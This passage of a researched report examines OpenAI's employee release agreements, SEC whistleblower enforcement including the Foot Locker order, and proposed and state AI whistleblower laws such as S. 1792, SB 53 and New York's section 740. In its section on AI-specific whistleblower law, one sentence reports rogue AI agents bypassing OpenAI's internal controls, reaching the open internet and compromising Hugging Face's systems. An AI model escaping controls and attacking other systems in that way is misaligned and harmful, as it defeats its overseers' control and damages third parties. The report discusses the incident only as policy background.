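Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, wrote to Altman on August 8. They saw a "discrepancy" between his public comments and reports of OpenAI's actions, and wanted to know "whether federal intervention may be necessary", as quoted in The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024). One of their examples was a 2022 test in India, in which Microsoft's Bing search engine used an unreleased version of GPT-4 before OpenAI's safety board had approved it.

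Warren and Trahan gave Altman until August 22 to address five matters, listed in Orrick's *Congressmembers write to tech firm on its non-disparagement clauses* (2024). These included the company's anonymous hotline for concerns, its employee handbook, the letter to senators on non-disparagement and its new conflicts policy. No reply to Warren and Trahan appears to be public either. After the deadline, OpenAI gave the public some of the information they wanted, since both versions of its policy describe the hotline.

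### What the SEC is known to have done

Kohn told The Washington Post in July 2024 that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but he didn't describe the response. The Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. In a statement carried by NDTV, an SEC spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny that anyone had filed a complaint.

As of early December 2026, the SEC has not published an order against OpenAI over its employee agreements, nor has it announced an investigation or a decision not to open one. AIWI notes that nobody has publicly disclosed whether the complaint led to any direct action.

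The SEC publishes the orders in which it settles cases under Rule 21F-17(a), so its silence means it has almost certainly not reached a settlement with OpenAI like the one with Monolith. But it normally keeps investigations confidential and rarely announces that it has dropped one. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the SEC closed 1,095 matters without enforcement action in fiscal year 2025. The SEC had never disclosed that number before. An OpenAI investigation could be among those matters or could still be open, or the SEC may never have started one.

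The SEC generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so it would have until 2029 to seek one over exit papers signed in the spring of 2024.

OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public could reveal more information. In June 2026 the company said it had confidentially submitted a proposed public offering to the SEC, as reported in Law360's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans*. It must publish its prospectus before it sells shares, and companies must disclose legal proceedings that matter to investors. However, a dispute likely to cost a few hundred thousand dollars might be too small to require disclosure.

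### Enforcement under Paul Atkins and the Foot Locker order

Kohn had addressed his letter to Gensler, who left the SEC in January 2025. The agency has brought fewer cases under his successor, Paul Atkins. Gibson Dunn counted 303 standalone enforcement actions in fiscal 2025, about 30 percent fewer than the year before. The number fell by another 22 percent, to 235, in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to Regulatory Oversight, a blog by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke.

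Atkins wants the SEC to concentrate on fraud, which is very different from a contract clause that nobody enforced. Cases under the whistleblower rule all but disappeared. The SEC's acting head of enforcement told a conference in March 2026 that if a company makes "an honest mistake", fixes it and helps any investors it harmed, "those are not the cases we are looking at". That statement would be very useful to OpenAI's defence.

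Two months later the SEC brought such a case. Its May 22 order, *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), found that the shoe retailer had broken Rule 21F-17(a) through separation agreements that about 148 departing employees signed between July 2020 and June 2024. Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) identified the settlement as the first of its kind since January 2025 and the first under Atkins.

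Foot Locker's agreements expressly allowed employees to file a charge with the SEC and take part in its investigations. But to get severance pay, employees had to waive "the right to receive any award of monetary or other benefits" that resulted. The SEC knew of no case in which Foot Locker had enforced the waiver or the waiver had kept someone from coming forward. Foot Locker began removing the waiver in March 2024, before SEC staff contacted it, but missed some templates until June. The SEC still found a violation, and Foot Locker agreed to pay $148,000 without admitting the findings.

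Much of this resembles OpenAI's situation. Both companies let people talk to the government but limited the money they could receive, and both began revising their documents before any known contact from the SEC. The order shows that under Atkins, as before, the SEC does not accept as a defence that a company never used a provision or corrected it early. The wording differs in OpenAI's favour, because Foot Locker named the SEC and wrote of an "award", whereas the waiver in OpenAI's leaked release covers "recovery". Foot Locker's waiver also had a sentence close to OpenAI's wording, about relief that an agency seeks for the employee, but the SEC objected to the whole provision and did not rule on that sentence alone.

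Lawyers disagree about how much one case shows about the SEC's priorities. Regulatory Oversight took it as a sign that the SEC will keep prioritizing whistleblower protection. Gibson Dunn stressed that it was a single action with a modest penalty, whereas the previous leadership brought such cases in batches. Gibson Dunn's reading fits the numbers better. Atkins's SEC evidently still considers award waivers unlawful, but it doesn't seem to be actively looking for them.

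The Foot Locker penalty also gives a rough idea of what OpenAI might face now. Debevoise noted that it works out at $1,000 per agreement, and Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) described it as a significant decrease from many earlier penalties. The SEC has never held to a fixed rate, and OpenAI is a much richer company than Foot Locker. But at Foot Locker's rate, OpenAI would pay $500,000 for 500 signed releases, half of the $1 million that the SEC's penalties must exceed before Kohn's clients could receive an award.

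## The push for whistleblower laws written for AI workers

Even a heavy SEC penalty against OpenAI would have done little for an engineer who considers a model dangerous but knows of no law the company has broken. The United States has no general whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only if they work for the government. Protections for private employees usually apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and most states protect only reports that someone broke the law, as Sayidali and colleagues explain.

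AI companies are subject to few safety laws. In July 2026 OpenAI said that rogue AI agents had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Sayidali and colleagues argue that an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body might have had no legal protection. Merken and Scarcella (2026) write in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it publicly unless it involves a data breach, harm to investors or consumers, or a rule for a specific industry. If the company can legally stay silent, an employee who knows about the behaviour has no violation to report.

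### From OpenAI's contracts to a Senate bill

Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in the U.S. Senate on May 15, 2025, nine months after questioning Altman about OpenAI's agreements. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, including Brian Schatz, who had led the five senators' letter to OpenAI in July 2024.

The bill's sponsors cited employee contracts as a main reason for it. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), an announcement from Senator Coons's office, blamed "restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements" for discouraging AI workers from going to the government. The announcement was about AI companies in general, but in June 2025 Senator Grassley's office cited his letter to Altman as background to the bill. Grassley also said in an interview published by his office that AI whistleblowers had come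 to him, but he didn't say whether they included Kohn's clients.

Kohn also joined the campaign. He chairs the board of the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group that backs the bill, and his law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, made its own case in *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*. The firm has an interest in the outcome because the bill would require losing employers to pay the employee's legal fees.

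### What the bill would do

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business, not just AI developers. A nurse who reports that a hospital is ignoring the dangers of an AI diagnostic system could therefore qualify.

People could report two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The clause about danger would close the gap because it doesn't require anyone to have broken a law.

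The bill would protect employees who were mistaken, as long as they reasonably believed that what they reported was a vulnerability or violation. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the test as good faith, but the bill's wording is stricter, since a sincere fear without a reasonable basis would not be enough.

The bill would protect workers who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. It would also protect reports to a supervisor or to a colleague with the authority to deal with the problem. It would not protect disclosures to journalists or the public, so an employee fired for signing an open letter like *A Right to Warn* would have no claim under it.

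Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department had not decided it within 180 days. The employee would have to show only that the report contributed to the employer's action. A successful employee would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Unlike the SEC's programme, the bill offers no award for the information itself.

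Under the bill, an employee would have up to six years to sue but would have to file with the Department of Labor first. For that filing, the bill borrows the airline whistleblower procedure, which normally allows only 90 days. Someone who relied on the six-year deadline could lose their claim.

No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first. On a plain reading, a departing OpenAI employee could have signed the general release and still sued for retaliation.

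The bill would not ban the kind of agreement that prompted it. Grassley told businesses in the interview that the legislation "isn't about upending any non-disclosure agreements". A company could keep an intimidating clause in its contracts and face no penalty until it punished someone for reporting. The bill would not give any agency a power like the SEC's to penalise the clause itself.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) propose a ban, modelled on Rule 21F-17, on imposing or keeping any agreement that workers could reasonably read as restricting protected reports. Their analysis, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, was written for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank. Their case is strong, because a right can't reassure employees who don't know about it. They cite a March 2026 report in which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor,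 found that sweeping NDAs discourage reporting even when no court would enforce them.

### The bill's path through Congress

The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. In June 2025, 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill, and House members had already introduced a companion bill, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*. A year later, the committee had still not acted, according to *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a page on the legislation-tracking site LegisLetter.

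Grassley and Coons then tried another route, offering nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as essential to pass. The Congressional Record (2026) for June 24 lists an amendment from the two senators, SA 6115, that is almost certainly this one. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", the routine treatment of an amendment that senators have filed but not yet debated.

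Cooper and Burke (2026) reported in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's version had only got through committee. No public record shows that either the amendment or the original bill had become law by early December 2026. The original bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, and supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

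Representative Lori Trahan, who had questioned Altman alongside Elizabeth Warren in 2024, released a discussion draft of a broader AI bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte on June 4, 2026. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), from Trahan's office, includes a section on "Anti-retaliation protection for AI whistleblowers". The sponsors had not formally introduced the bill when the law firm DLA Piper summarised the draft in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*.

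The draft involves a trade-off for whistleblowers. For three years, it would override state laws on developing AI models, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). California's protections for AI whistleblowers are part of its frontier safety law, so they might be overridden too. States could keep laws that apply to every industry, probably including New York's main whistleblower protection.

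### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. It also forbids contracts that prevent those reports, and on this point goes further than Grassley's bill.

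But few reports and few people qualify for protection. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The employee's job must involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors don't qualify, and neither do ordinary software engineers who see something alarming. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards.

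The criticism of the job requirement is persuasive. Denying a witness protection because the company assigned them to a different team does not benefit the state. California's general whistleblower law still protects workers who don't meet the requirement, but only if they reasonably suspect that someone broke a law or regulation.

New York has a broader rule. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects employees in any industry who report a practice they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the practice is legal. They can tell a supervisor or a public body, though they must usually make a good-faith effort to alert the employer before going to a public body.

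In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints (FingerLakes1.com, *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). The state's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety measures and report incidents quickly, and James will be able to sue companies that violate it. The act should give employees more violations to report, but their protection against being fired for reporting comes mainly from section 740 of the state's Labor Law.

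### How the laws would treat a report about rushed testing

Suppose an employee believes that their company cut safety tests short to meet a launch date, much as The Washington Post reported of OpenAI and GPT-4 Omni. The employee knows of no law that the company broke and wants to tell the government. Their protection would depend on what else they know:

| Law | The company shortened tests, with no alarming results | An early test found a serious danger, but the company launched anyway | The company falsely claimed to have finished the tests |
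|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 21F-17(a) | No | Only if the company may have misled investors | Yes, if the claim may have misled investors |
| SB 53 | Probably not | Yes, for safety staff, if the danger is catastrophic | Yes, for safety staff, if the claim concerned catastrophic risk |
| New York law | Doubtful | Yes, if it threatens public health or safety | Yes, if the employee reasonably believes the claim was illegal |
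| Federal bill | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, if the employee reasonably believes the claim broke federal law |

If a company skips a safety test and there are no alarming results to report, an employee will find it hard to say what the danger is. Testing is how a company finds out whether a model can, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon. Without the test, the employee can say only that nobody knows whether the model is dangerous, which may not count as reporting a "specific" danger, the word used in California, New York and the federal bill. The employee would have a stronger case if they could point to an earlier model that failed the same test, or to a known weakness that the missing test would have checked.

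SB 53 offers a way around this problem because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer promised the tests in its framework, skipping them could itself break the law. A member of the safety staff could then report the breach without proving that the model was dangerous. Other California employees could use the state's general whistleblower law.

If the company lied about the tests, more laws become relevant. Merken and Scarcella note that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can pursue companies that misrepresent the safety of their AI systems. Such a misrepresentation could count as a violation of federal law under Grassley's bill. Rule 21F-17(a) would help only if the lie mattered to investors, which would be much easier to show for a promise about testing in a prospectus than for a vague remark on a company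 blog.

New York's law mainly helps people who work in New York, and OpenAI is based in San Francisco. In the hardest case, OpenAI's own policy on raising concerns would protect employees more than any of these laws, if a court would enforce it.

### Arguments over the federal bill

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to pass the bill, but they object to the words "failure to appropriately respond". Federal employees can report a substantial and specific danger without criticising anyone's response to it. Gitau and colleagues think AI workers would have to show both a danger and an inadequate response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to a token measure it had taken.

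They somewhat overstate the burden, because an employee would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. But the phrase would still invite lawsuits over what counts as "appropriate", and it could leave employees unprotected if they raised the alarm before the company had a chance to respond. Removing it would weaken the bill only slightly, if at all.

Another gap affects outside testers. AI companies often let independent organisations test a model before launch without paying them. If a researcher at one of these organisations discovered that the developer had misreported test results, the bill wouldn't protect them from the developer, because it isn't their employer. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone a company gives access to under a written agreement. They cite *Lawson v. FMR*, in which the Supreme Court extended a corporate fraud law's whistleblower protections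 to employees of a public company's contractors.

Sayidali and colleagues say the defence bill amendment added contractors, but the original bill already covers independent contractors. The unpaid testers are the group still not covered.

It is also unclear whether the bill would protect equity, the source of OpenAI's leverage in 2024. The bill provides for double back pay but does not mention shares, and Gitau and colleagues say courts have not settled whether unvested equity counts. They cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. A judge could use the bill's allowance for "any other appropriate remedy" to restore lost shares, and its ban on discrimination in "post-employment" terms might cover a former employee shut out of a tender offer. But unless the bill named equity, an employee deciding whether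 to speak could not be sure a court would read it that way.

Gitau and colleagues' most ambitious proposal would protect people who go public when official channels have failed, would be futile, or are too slow for an imminent and serious danger. It resembles the fourth request in *A Right to Warn*. Gitau and colleagues acknowledge that allowing employees to go directly to the public would be unprecedented in the United States. Companies would also have the most reason to fight this proposal, because they could not make a secret confidential again after it was published.

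Companies could also object that the existing bill puts trade secrets at risk. An employee could give confidential test results to any member of Congress, and the bill does not require the member to keep them private. Grassley has said he does not intend to end "companies' rights to confidentiality", but the bill includes no safeguard for those rights.

The uncertainty also works against employees. The bill protects "any lawful act" of reporting, and a company might argue that breaking a confidentiality agreement is not lawful. Gitau and colleagues read the bill's ban on waivers to mean that a company can't enforce an NDA against someone who makes a protected report. That reading is sensible, but the bill contains no such express rule. The Defend Trade Secrets Act doesn't fully solve the problem, because its protection for reports covers only suspected violations of law, and the bill is meant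 to help people who have none to report.

A company could also call the bill vague. Its definition of AI is very broad, and a federal violation need only be "related to or committed during" AI work, which might include unpaid overtime at an AI laboratory. The danger standard is less of a problem because courts have interpreted "substantial and specific danger" in cases about federal employees for three decades. A judge would still have to decide how the standard applies to a model that might help with a cyberattack, but those cases give employers more guidance than a new phrase would.

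The bill also overlaps with existing law. Someone who reports securities fraud at an AI company to the SEC is already protected against retaliation, with remedies that include double back pay. Offering the same remedy under a second law might lead to some duplicate litigation, but employees often can't tell in advance whether a safety problem is also a securities violation, and under current law their protection can depend on guessing correctly.
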